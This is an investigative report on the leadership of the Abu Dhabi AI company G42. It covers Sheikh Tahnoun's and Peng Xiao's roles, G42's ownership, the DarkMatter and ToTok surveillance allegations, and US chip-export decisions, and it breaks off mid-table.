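# The leadership of G42: Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed and Peng Xiao

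## Who runs G42 and where their authority comes from

G42 (Group 42), founded in 2018, is an artificial intelligence (AI) holding company based in Abu Dhabi, the capital and largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its subsidiaries include Khazna, which runs data centres, and Presight, which sells data analytics software. Other units offer cloud computing and AI products to hospitals, energy firms, banks and government departments. G42 also has a leading role in a five-gigawatt AI campus that the UAE is developing with the United States, and in Stargate UAE, a data centre project with OpenAI.

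Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42's board, and Peng Xiao, a China-born technology executive who studied in the United States, is group chief executive. Xiao's authority comes mostly from his job. Sheikh Tahnoun draws most of his from outside the company, as a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, the UAE's national security adviser, and the chairman of institutions that manage a good deal of Abu Dhabi's state money.

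### Sheikh Tahnoun's offices

Sheikh Tahnoun, born in 1968, is a son of Sheikh Zayed, the UAE's first president, and a younger brother of Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the current president. The relationship matters because Sheikh Mohamed is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, who issues the emirate's laws and fills its senior posts, though being his brother carries no powers of its own. According to Wired's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, Zayed treated the six sons of his favourite wife, including these two, as his most important heirs.

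Sheikh Tahnoun was in business well before he held senior office. He started his private holding company, Royal Group, in the late 1990s and used it in the mid-2000s to develop Hydra, a 32-processor chess computer that was for a time among the world's strongest players. He and Hydra entered online tournaments as a team and usually won. Hydra's chief architect wrote on a chess forum in 2005 that the sponsor loved to play with it day and night, so his interest in AI is much older than G42.

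Sheikh Tahnoun's main federal post is national security adviser. He became deputy adviser in 2013, and Sheikh Khalifa, then the president, promoted him by decree in 2016. He formally reports to the chairman of the Supreme Council for National Security, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, but Wired reports that the post in practice put him fully in charge of UAE intelligence. Outlook India also lists food security, energy independence and technological sovereignty among his responsibilities, so he has an official interest in whose chips and network equipment G42 uses.

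In 2023 Sheikh Mohamed made Sheikh Tahnoun deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. The title's own powers are hard to determine, and the councils and boards he leads show more clearly what he can decide in the emirate. He held both posts in October 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026).

The most important of those councils for G42 is the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Sheikh Mohamed created by law in 2024. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, it develops and carries out the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoun is chairman, and Sheikh Mohamed's son, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, is vice chairman. Xiao is one of the four ordinary members.

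He also chairs MGX, the technology investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, while Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi runs it as managing director and chief executive. As chair, he has a say in where very large sums are invested. According to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), the directors used the board's third meeting of 2026 to review MGX's part in a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $5 billion round for the software firm Databricks, and its investment in SpaceX. They also discussed the growing revenue of OpenAI, another portfolio company.

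The largest pool of money he oversees as chairman is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a sovereign wealth fund with estimated assets of more than $1 trillion. It invests the state's surplus, which comes mostly from oil. Al Bayan's *توسيع الذكاء الاصطناعي في أعمال «أبوظبي للاستثمار»* (2026) reports that he presided over a board meeting in late November 2026, so he still holds the post. The directors reviewed the year's performance and the fund's growing use of AI to analyse and manage investments. His brother Sheikh Hamed serves under him as managing director.

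Outlook India lists Sheikh Tahnoun as chairman of three private or semi-private companies: First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender; International Holding Company, since April 2020; and Royal Group, which has more than 60 companies and about 20,000 employees in property, construction, aviation and hotels. As chairman, he leads the boards that set strategy and oversee the managers, and he also owns Royal Group. The list dates from July 2026 but includes a fund he no longer controlled by then, so it is weaker evidence of his current posts than the official reports on ADIA and MGX.

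That fund is ADQ, a state holding company active in energy, food, health care and logistics. Sheikh Tahnoun chaired its fourth board meeting of 2025 on 19 December, according to ADQ (2025). Six weeks later the emirate was rolling the $263 billion fund into L'IMAD, a new state investment company under the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) interpreted the move as sharply raising Sheikh Khaled's standing.

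Sheikh Tahnoun kept some oversight of Abu Dhabi's state investments. In June 2026 he chaired a meeting of the Investment Affairs Council, which reviews the performance of ADIA, L'IMAD, the state investor Mubadala and the national oil company. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs Investment Affairs Council meeting* describes members reviewing first-quarter results and investment plans for the rest of the year, but does not mention them approving or blocking a deal. His role therefore appears to be indirect supervision, with much less authority than chairing the fund.

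### What the $1.5 trillion counts

Profiles of Sheikh Tahnoun often cite a figure of $1.5 trillion. Wired's headline called it a fortune he controls, but the article, which credits the number to Bloomberg News, better describes it as an empire he directly oversees. On recent estimates, ADIA makes up at least two thirds of the total, and adding ADQ's $263 billion would bring the sum to nearly $1.3 trillion. The rest is presumably in the bank and the conglomerates. The figure no longer describes what he chairs, because ADQ has since gone to the crown prince.

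Sheikh Tahnoun can own very little of this in the ordinary sense. ADIA and Mubadala invest for the emirate, and such funds are overseen by the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which Sheikh Khalifa created in 2020. The ruler chairs it and the crown prince is vice-chairman. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khalifa bin Zayed issues law establish Supreme Council Financial Economic Affairs*, each fund's board draws up its own strategy, the council approves it, and the board then settles its annual plans independently. Sheikh Tahnoun has a say both as a fund chairman and on the council, where Gulf News' *Sheikh Khalifa issues law to establish Supreme Council* lists him among the founding members. But the ruler can remove him as chairman of a fund. In ADQ's case, a reorganisation took $263 billion out of his control, whereas an owner would have had to sell it or give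 it away.

Sheikh Tahnoun's own wealth lies mainly in Royal Group, and outsiders can't say with confidence how large it is. *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon*, from the hidden-wealth newsletter Whale Hunting, describes Royal Group, ADQ, International Holding Company and G42 as so intermixed that no one will ever fully untangle them. That may be too pessimistic about the listed companies, which publish accounts, but it is fair for G42.

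### Who owns G42

G42 is a private company and seldom discloses the size of its shareholders' stakes. Two short accounts from the time of Microsoft's 2024 investment describe its ownership differently. International Intrigue's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE AI firm after secret US government talks* says without qualification that Royal Group controls the company. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* gives a more cautious account, saying that G42 started under Royal Group in 2018, got most of its funding from within the UAE, and then added outside shareholders.

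Company statements partly support the second account. In 2020 Mubadala took a minority stake in G42 in exchange for two of its own businesses, the IT services firm Injazat and the data centre company Khazna, according to Khan's *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, which cites Mubadala's announcement. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, becoming G42's first US investor. Mubadala had put $2 billion into a Silver Lake fund a few months earlier, according to Middle East AI News. Microsoft invested next, and in late 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office still called it a minority shareholder. *Invent a Better Everyday*, on G42's website, names all three as investors but gives no percentages.

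The most formal document on who controls G42 comes from its subsidiary Presight, which trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and must publish accounts. The *Review report and condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2026) lists Group 42 Holding Ltd, a private company registered in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, as Presight's parent and controlling party, and lists no owner above G42. International accounting rules require a company to name its ultimate controlling party if that is someone other than the parent, so the omission would be consistent with no single shareholder controlling G42. But these are condensed half-year accounts, which can leave out a lot, so the omission is weak evidence.

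The documents show that Mubadala and Microsoft each took a minority stake and that Silver Lake bought a stake for a known sum. Royal Group may well hold the largest share, perhaps a majority, but no company document cited here confirms this.

The same accounts indicate that the state and its companies have been major customers of G42. Presight earned 1.4 billion dirhams (about $380 million) in the first half of 2026, about 47 per cent of it from related parties, a category that includes the government of Abu Dhabi and companies under common control. A year earlier the share was about 87 per cent.

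Khazna's named owners also have overlapping leadership. G42 is the majority shareholder, and Khazna (2025) announced MGX and Silver Lake as new minority shareholders in March 2025. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both G42 and MGX, and the head of Silver Lake sits on G42's board.

### The board and the chief executive

G42's board had seven members at its last meeting of 2025, counting Sheikh Tahnoun. Most of them meet in other rooms as well.

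| G42 director | Main position elsewhere | Abu Dhabi's AI council | MGX board meeting, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun (chairman) | National security adviser, deputy ruler | Chairman | Chaired |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala | Member | Attended |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chief executive of L'IMAD | Member | Attended |
| Peng Xiao | None comparable; G42 is his main job | Member | Attended |
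| Martin Edelman | American lawyer | No | Attended |
| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft | No | Not listed |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake | No | Not listed |

Al Mubarak, Durban and Smith each represent an investor. Durban joined when Silver Lake invested, and Smith when Microsoft did. Al Zaabi's position shows how little the rise of L'IMAD, the crown prince's fund, has separated the camps at the top. He runs the fund day to day, and Al Mubarak sits on its board, as Varghese reported in *Abu Dhabi names board for new sovereign investment firm L'IMAD*. Edelman has long advised the emirate, and Wired calls him its most trusted American lawyer. He is a fairly recent addition to G42's board. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, did not list him at the board's last meeting of 2024, when the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio had a seat.

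Three of the seven board members are Americans from outside the Emirati state, and Smith and Durban answer to their own shareholders. The three could object to a decision, and a resignation by Microsoft's president would hurt G42. But four of the seven also sit on the AI council, and they form a majority if each board member has one vote.

According to his official biography, Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Peng Xiao*, Xiao is responsible for G42's business and investment strategies and for its portfolio of companies in fields such as smart cities, health care, energy, education and finance. He also chairs the hospital and is a founding trustee of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Before moving to the UAE, he was chief technology officer of the American software firm MicroStrategy. His seat on the AI council is unusual because it lets him help write the policy under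 which his own company works.

Below him, G42 has internal bodies that check how it uses AI. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an executive council, a review committee, and a separate committee for the most advanced models and for sensitive uses.

### From state policy to a company project

The decision to build up computing capacity is the easiest to follow from one level to the next. The 2024 law made the AI council, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, responsible for AI infrastructure and investment. At the end of 2025, he chaired the G42 board meeting that reviewed strategy for 2026 and beyond. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the directors backed further growth in "sovereign-grade" computing, meaning capacity that meets a state's own requirements for control and security, and wider use of AI agents in health care, finance and government services. They also committed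 to keeping G42's technology in line with national values and security requirements, on which Sheikh Tahnoun advises the president.

Xiao then has to turn this into business. In the same announcement, he credited Sheikh Tahnoun's leadership and listed sovereign computing first among the things G42 was building. Mansoor Al Mansoori, chief executive of G42 International, does part of this work. G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI* lists speeding up the five-gigawatt campus and Stargate UAE among his tasks. He is also a member of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's government, which the crown prince chairs.

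The official accounts of these meetings list who attended and what topics were discussed, but record no votes, dissent or instructions from the council to the company. So it is impossible to tell whether the council directs G42 or G42's managers supply the policy that the council adopts. Because Xiao sits on both bodies, it could easily be some of each.

The Emirati state and G42 can act together without Sheikh Tahnoun being present. *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42 signed preliminary agreements in Greece in October 2026 on AI infrastructure, government services, life sciences and smart cities. A photograph G42 supplied from Athens shows Emirati and Greek representatives with Sheikh Khaled, who was not a G42 director at the end of 2025.

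## Peng Xiao's earlier career and the surveillance allegations

Peng Xiao worked in American business software before moving to the UAE in about 2015. There he ran Pegasus, a data analysis subsidiary of the Emirati cybersecurity company DarkMatter, before becoming chief executive of G42. The surveillance allegations about him come from those two jobs. Former US intelligence employees at DarkMatter hacked phones for the Emirati government, and G42 held shares in ToTok, a messaging app that US officials reportedly judged to be an Emirati spying tool. The extent of Xiao's own involvement in either affair is much less clear.

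### From MicroStrategy to Abu Dhabi

Xiao's official biographies on the websites of M42, a health company whose board he chairs, and the energy conference ADIPEC are nearly identical. Both say he was chief technology officer, chief information officer and senior executive vice president of MicroStrategy, whose software helps companies analyse their data. They credit him with a decade in enterprise software but give no dates, so it is unclear how much of that time he spent at MicroStrategy. They also leave out his studies in the United States and his years at Pegasus, so he appears to have gone straight from MicroStrategy to G42.

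Xiao probably moved to the UAE in early 2015. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, quoted him telling a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023 that he had come "almost nine years ago" to answer a call from the nation.

At the same event Xiao confirmed that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati national. The New York Times had reported this two days earlier, in an article that also disclosed a classified CIA report on him. He said he was "very happy" to take Emirati citizenship because of the work he was doing in the country. Gordon's article gives no date for the change, so it does not show whether he was still an American when he ran Pegasus.

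### Pegasus

Pegasus sold police forces and cities "big data" systems, which combine and search very large sets of records. The company was unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. In December 2016 it signed a preliminary agreement with Dubai Police. According to DarkMatter's press release *Pegasus* (2016), the company would supply a data platform and develop analytic tools on it to help solve and prevent crime. By early 2018 it had a contract with the force. The press release calls Pegasus "a DarkMatter company", so DarkMatter itself acknowledged the link between the two firms.

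Security MEA's *Pegasus and Huawei sign a global strategic MoU* (2017) names Xiao as chief executive of Pegasus when the company signed an agreement with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The two companies planned to combine Pegasus's analytics with Huawei's Public Safety Cloud and sell the result for "smart" and "safe" cities. Safe-city systems typically connect cameras, sensors and police databases.

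Xiao ran a company that sold surveillance technology in a country that human rights groups have long criticised for targeting activists. But these announcements describe data analysis for the police, which is a different business from breaking into phones.

Xiao moved to G42 at some point between 2018, when the company started, and January 2020. An Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews that month called him G42's chief executive and said he had run Pegasus "for years".

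### DarkMatter and Project Raven

In January 2018, DarkMatter's chief executive, Faisal al-Bannai, acknowledged to journalists that the company employed former analysts from the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, and had close business ties to the Emirati government. He denied that DarkMatter did any hacking.

Reuters contradicted him a year later, in January 2019. Its investigation found that DarkMatter had hired former NSA operatives, whose targets included human rights activists and foreign governments as well as suspected militants, according to BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company*. The operatives called the programme Project Raven. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, which draws on the Reuters reporting, describes how they used a tool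 named Karma to break into the iPhones of prominent critics of the UAE's human rights record. Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who had worked on the programme, told Reuters that its targets included Americans. Other former operatives said they had believed the work was legal because their superiors promised them the US government had approved it.

US prosecutors later made similar allegations in court. In September 2021 three former members of the programme, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay $1.685 million, give up their security clearances and cooperate with the FBI. In exchange the Justice Department deferred prosecuting them for conspiring to break export control and hacking laws.

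HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M* reproduces much of the department's account. The three men first worked for an American contractor, which had US permission to help an Emirati agency on condition that nobody targeted Americans. In January 2016 they left for an Emirati company that offered higher pay and a larger budget, and continued the work without the new US licence they needed. Their team, called Cyber Intelligence-Operations, built Karma and then Karma 2, two "zero-click" systems that could compromise a phone without its owner doing anything. Team members used them to steal login details and then took data from the victims' online accounts. Updates from the phones' maker in 2016 and 2017 limited both tools, though they still worked on phones with older software.

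The department called the employer only "U.A.E. CO", but Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* identifies it as DarkMatter.

None of these accounts places Xiao in Project Raven. The case against him rests on proximity, since he ran Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, during at least part of the period that prosecutors described (January 2016 to November 2019). A senior manager in the group could well have heard about the hacking. But Pegasus was a separate business with its own customers, and a clandestine team would have had good reason to keep its work from colleagues.

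### ToTok

ToTok is a better test of the allegations about Xiao because it is directly linked to G42. The app appeared in 2019 and offered free messages, voice calls and video calls. This was very attractive in the UAE, which blocks calls on WhatsApp, Skype and FaceTime, and where most residents are foreigners, many with family abroad. Millions of people downloaded it within months. Its co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, told the Associated Press that Emirati regulators had approved it quickly, which he attributed to its small share of the market.

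On 22 December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the app ToTok to try to track its users' conversations, movements, relationships, appointments, sounds and images. According to Fortune (2019), the newspaper cited American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment, as well as its own investigation. The newspaper also reported that ToTok's publisher, Breej Holding, was most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter. The assessment remains secret, so outsiders can't judge the officials' evidence.

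#### What the app collected

The Times had asked Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and former NSA hacker, to examine the iPhone version. *Mass Surveillance, is an (un)Complicated Business* (Wardle, 2019) describes how he installed it on a phone with Apple's restrictions removed and decrypted the data it sent. The app asked for access to the microphone, camera, location, photos, calendar and contacts. If a user allowed access to contacts, it tried to upload the entire address book to ToTok's server. It also sent the user's exact coordinates to a weather service if given access to location. Pictures that users sent each other went through ToTok's server too, apparently encrypted. Much of the code came from YeeCall, an existing calling app.

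Wardle found no malware or backdoor in ToTok and concluded that the app simply did what it claimed to do. Ziani quoted this in the app's defence but left out Wardle's next point, that if the spying claims were true, this ordinary behaviour was the genius of the scheme. A government that blocks the popular calling apps and offers a free replacement has little need to hack anyone, because people will hand over their contacts and location themselves.

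Wardle could not establish whether ToTok's operators could read messages. A reporter on Alabama Public Radio (2019) said that the app could see what people wrote, but Wardle had little time for the analysis and did not know whether the app used end-to-end encryption, which makes messages unreadable to the company that carries them. His work is good evidence of what data left the phone, but not of who looked at it afterwards. The only public account of that comes from the unnamed officials.

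#### The removals and the replies

Google and Apple removed ToTok from their stores on 19 and 20 December, after the Times had contacted them and shortly before it published. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company takes reports of security and privacy violations seriously and acts when it finds policy breaches. The spokesperson did not name a particular violation, and Apple did not respond to the Associated Press, so the removals add little to the evidence of spying. Google restored the app in early January 2020 and removed it again in mid-February. An American diplomat, speaking anonymously, said that US embassy and consular staff in the UAE were also ordered to delete it from government devices, but only after the Times report.

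ToTok's management denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by Gadgets 360, the company contrasted its values with those of people who "promote fear and hatred". Ziani said ToTok did not collect conversation data and asked for the same access as other messaging apps. He blamed the criticism on professional jealousy and trade tensions between the United States and China, without offering evidence. The Emirati authorities said they prohibited unlawful interception.

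#### What the company records show

The firmest evidence about who was behind ToTok comes from the company register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone. The register listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder, according to iNFOnews, but Ziani said there was another substantial investor, whom he refused to name. The records for ToTok and Breej disappeared from the online register after the allegations and returned only when an Associated Press journalist asked about them. A spokeswoman blamed a data migration.

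Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, used the register to look for the people behind the companies. He found that three of them each had a single director with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun:

- Hamad Khalfan al-Shamsi, the director of G42, was the public relations manager of Sheikh Tahnoun's office.
- Hassan al-Rumaithi, the director of Breej Holding, was Sheikh Tahnoun's adopted son.
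- Osama al-Ahdali, the director of ToTok Technology, was an executive at Sheikh Tahnoun's Royal Group.

The register establishes the directors' names, but their ties to Sheikh Tahnoun rest on Marczak's investigation. He explained on the podcast Malicious Life how he identified one director, Al-Rumaithi. The birthday in Al-Rumaithi's voter record matched the one in news reports about a martial arts fighter of the same name, which described the fighter as Sheikh Tahnoun's adopted son. The method is sensible, and three directors with such ties are unlikely to be a coincidence. The ties make it probable that ToTok belonged to Sheikh Tahnoun's circle, but they are much weaker evidence that he ordered any spying or received any data.

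Marczak also pointed to earlier spying by Sheikh Tahnoun's office. In 2012 researchers traced a spyware attack on an Emirati activist to Sheikh Tahnoun's offices. The spyware came from the Italian firm Hacking Team, and documents later leaked from the firm showed that an entity he headed had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. Marczak's account makes the ToTok allegation more plausible but does not prove it.

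Marczak said that ToTok's developers had first called the app "Group 42 IM", and that the same people had probably worked on both the app and G42. He added that the Emirati authorities had apparently broken up DarkMatter after the Reuters investigation and sent its units to other companies, and that G42 appeared to have received one of them. He cited no documents for the transfer in the interview.

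### Did Xiao run ToTok?

*American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Democrats on the US Senate's banking committee, makes the stronger claim that Xiao "previously ran" a social media app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spy tool. For this, it cites Gordon's article and a New York Times article of 27 November 2023 by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong. Gordon does not mention ToTok. The report puts its description of the spy tool in quotation marks, apparently quoting the Times, but "previously ran" is its own wording. The phrase may be a paraphrase of the Times or loose shorthand for running the company that held the shares.

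The available records support only the looser reading. Xiao was chief executive of G42 when the Associated Press found the company listed as ToTok's shareholder, so he was well placed to know about the app and perhaps to direct it. But he was not the registered director of Breej, ToTok Technology or G42, and it was Ziani who represented the app publicly. No source cited here describes Xiao making a decision about ToTok.

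### How strong each link is

| Link | Kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao ran Pegasus, a DarkMatter company | Documented | DarkMatter's press release; Security MEA |
| G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder | Documented | Company register, reported by iNFOnews |
| The Emirati government spied through ToTok | Reported from unnamed officials | New York Times, on a secret US assessment |
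| Breej was a front affiliated with DarkMatter | Inferred | New York Times, from technical analysis and expert interviews |
| Sheikh Tahnoun was behind ToTok | Inferred | Marczak, from the directors' ties to him |
| G42 took over a DarkMatter unit | Inferred | Marczak, in cautious terms |
| Xiao personally ran ToTok | Asserted, perhaps inferred from his job at G42 | Senate Banking Democrats |
| Xiao took part in Project Raven | None found | No source cited here makes the claim |

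G42 told the Associated Press that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever", and did not respond to further questions. This may be true of ownership, since none of the records described here shows either company holding shares in the other. But it is hard to accept with regard to staff, because G42's chief executive had run a DarkMatter subsidiary, and BuzzFeed News reported that he was one of several staff the two companies had in common.

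## How their records affected US decisions on G42

US officials feared mainly that American chips and software sold to G42 could reach the Chinese military, and Xiao's past and Sheikh Tahnoun's role in Emirati intelligence made them more wary. In 2023 the Biden administration pressed G42 to cut its Chinese ties. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved a large sale of chips to G42, ten months after a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly bought nearly half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company.

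### The Chinese connections

Two of G42's Chinese partners caused particular concern: Huawei, which had supplied much of G42's technology infrastructure, and the genetics company BGI, which worked with it in health care. In March 2023 the US Commerce Department added several BGI subsidiaries to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive controlled American goods only under licence. The department cited the risk that the subsidiaries' genetic data would help the Chinese government monitor people.

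In November 2023, The New York Times made the US pressure on G42 public. Officials speaking on background told the paper that the Biden administration had urged the company to drop Huawei and other Chinese firms, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. The agency evidently took an interest in him, but the report's contents, including its conclusions, remain secret.

Xiao told the Fortune conference two days later that he had not finished reading the article because "something more important happened". According to Gordon, Xiao also said that G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but conceded that it lost that control once data or models reached its customers. This loss of control was central to the American worry about where the technology would go after G42 had it. Talal Al Kaissi, another G42 executive, told the Times that the company was working with Microsoft to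 replace older equipment, some of it Chinese, and complied fully with regulations.

Xiao soon gave a plainer answer. He told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose and could not work with both sides.

### The House committee's letter

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He wrote that Xiao ran or was affiliated with a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and human rights abuses. As evidence, he cited documents that the committee had reviewed but did not publish with the letter.

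Xiao's earlier career was central to the request. Five of the 13 companies were Chinese branches of DarkMatter, and a sixth was Pegasus Technology (Beijing), a subsidiary of the company he once ran. Gallagher, citing the news site The Wire China, wrote that Xiao was the subsidiary's executive director. A seventh was the Beijing company behind YeeCall, the calling app that supplied much of ToTok's code.

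The directorship links Xiao to China more directly than anything in the DarkMatter or ToTok affairs, but it is not evidence that he passed technology to the army. Gallagher also called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42, which G42 had denied. He asked Commerce to find out whether Xiao and G42 were using their ties to Carnegie Mellon University and to the AI university in Abu Dhabi for illegal technology transfers, but did not allege that they were.

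The committee's public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses a Chinese scientist with links to G42 of stealing American military-funded research. In the letter itself, Gallagher wrote only that the scientist had worked on such research while taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

Gallagher gave Commerce until 2 February to explain any decision to leave a company off the list. Commerce has not added G42, and in 2026 it put G42 on a list of approved buyers.

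### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation about G42 and China appeared in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that, according to Biden-era US intelligence, China had used technology from G42 to improve its missiles. The Senate Banking Democrats call the technology American, but the only source they cite is the Financial Times article, which has "UAE technology" in its headline. The headline is closer to the original reporting, so the technology was more likely Emirati.

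The difference matters legally because passing on controlled American technology could break US export law, whereas sharing Emirati technology might break no American rule. Sharing Emirati technology would still be a good reason to distrust the company with advanced chips. The intelligence predated the Trump administration, which approved a large chip sale to G42 less than four weeks after the article appeared.

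### What Washington asked for

In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, who had worked for the agency for more than two decades, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover to judge whether the United States could trust G42 with advanced technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, reports that he examined G42's leaders, partners and security practices. It says he paid particular attention to Sheikh Tahnoun, and to Xiao and the company's past dealings with Chinese technology and surveillance firms.

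Gannon's job gradually changed as Emirati officials began to learn from him what G42 would have to do before Washington let it have sensitive technology. The company then reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese equipment and accepted stricter security rules. The Journal reported that the operation helped to ease suspicion of G42. This was practical, but it meant that the officer assessing the company was also helping it to pass that assessment. Outsiders can't tell how far that affected the CIA's judgement.

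These changes helped make possible Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. The deal included a binding security framework that the US and Emirati governments helped shape, and it gave Microsoft its seat on G42's board. This let Microsoft observe the company from the inside, which an export licence alone would not let the US government do. Some lawmakers and security officials still objected that advanced chips and AI systems had military uses and that the UAE did too much business with China.

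American doubts about Sheikh Tahnoun and Xiao led to controls on G42's equipment, investments and partners. None of the reported conditions required the company to replace either man, and Sheikh Tahnoun remained chairman and Xiao chief executive.

#### The China fund

G42 also promised to sell its Chinese holdings. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee regard the transfer as a possible attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing.

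Lunate is widely reported to belong to Sheikh Tahnoun's business network, so transferring the Chinese investments to it did little to separate him from them. But US officials worried most about Chinese access to G42's chips and data centres, which a shareholding in a Chinese company does not by itself provide. Replacing Huawei's equipment was probably more important for security than the transfer.

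### The chip approvals

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement on 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would receive a fifth. The company's first large approval came on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of its planned share for one year.

Xiao called the decision a move "from planning into execution". He added that G42 would match in the United States what it built in the UAE, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. G42 was to run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of compliance rules it designed to meet the Commerce Department's requirements.

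In February 2026 G42 announced that it would also contribute a security framework for advanced chips to Pax Silica, a State Department programme to protect the AI supply chain. The Senate Democrats object that this lets a company once dependent on Huawei help write standards for its own purchases.

The largest concession came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department let G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, received the same right. They can also import certain military and dual-use goods under a separate licence exception, which G42 can't use.

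The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* cautions that much of the press coverage overstated the change. Licensing rules remain, and only buyers approved by name can avoid them. The effect on G42 is still large because it has that approval. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the company no longer needed licences for AI chips and servers. The Commerce Department can still restrict G42 because the approval does not override controls on particular users, such as the Entity List.

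The approval also expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by then or apply again. The Commerce Secretary would decide on a new application after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The notice does not explain what becoming a US company would involve.

Days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Only a large sale could make G42 an American company, and that could weaken Sheikh Tahnoun's control of it.

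### The World Liberty investment

On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoun had backed a secret purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, signed the deal four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

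Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty, met Sheikh Tahnoun in the UAE in December 2024, shortly after Trump chose him as Middle East envoy. About a week after the trip, someone registered two companies named Aryam Investment 1, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

The purchase also directly linked World Liberty to G42's management. Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. Fiacc Larkin, another G42 executive, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. Xiao was therefore helping to oversee the president's family business while G42 needed the administration to approve its chips.

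A second deal involved MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer invests the money buyers pay and normally keeps the interest, so World Liberty could profit for as long as Binance held the tokens. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 per cent return would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

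| Date | Deals with World Liberty | US decisions affecting G42 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 per cent | |
| 31 March 2025 | | Investment screeners clear G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras |
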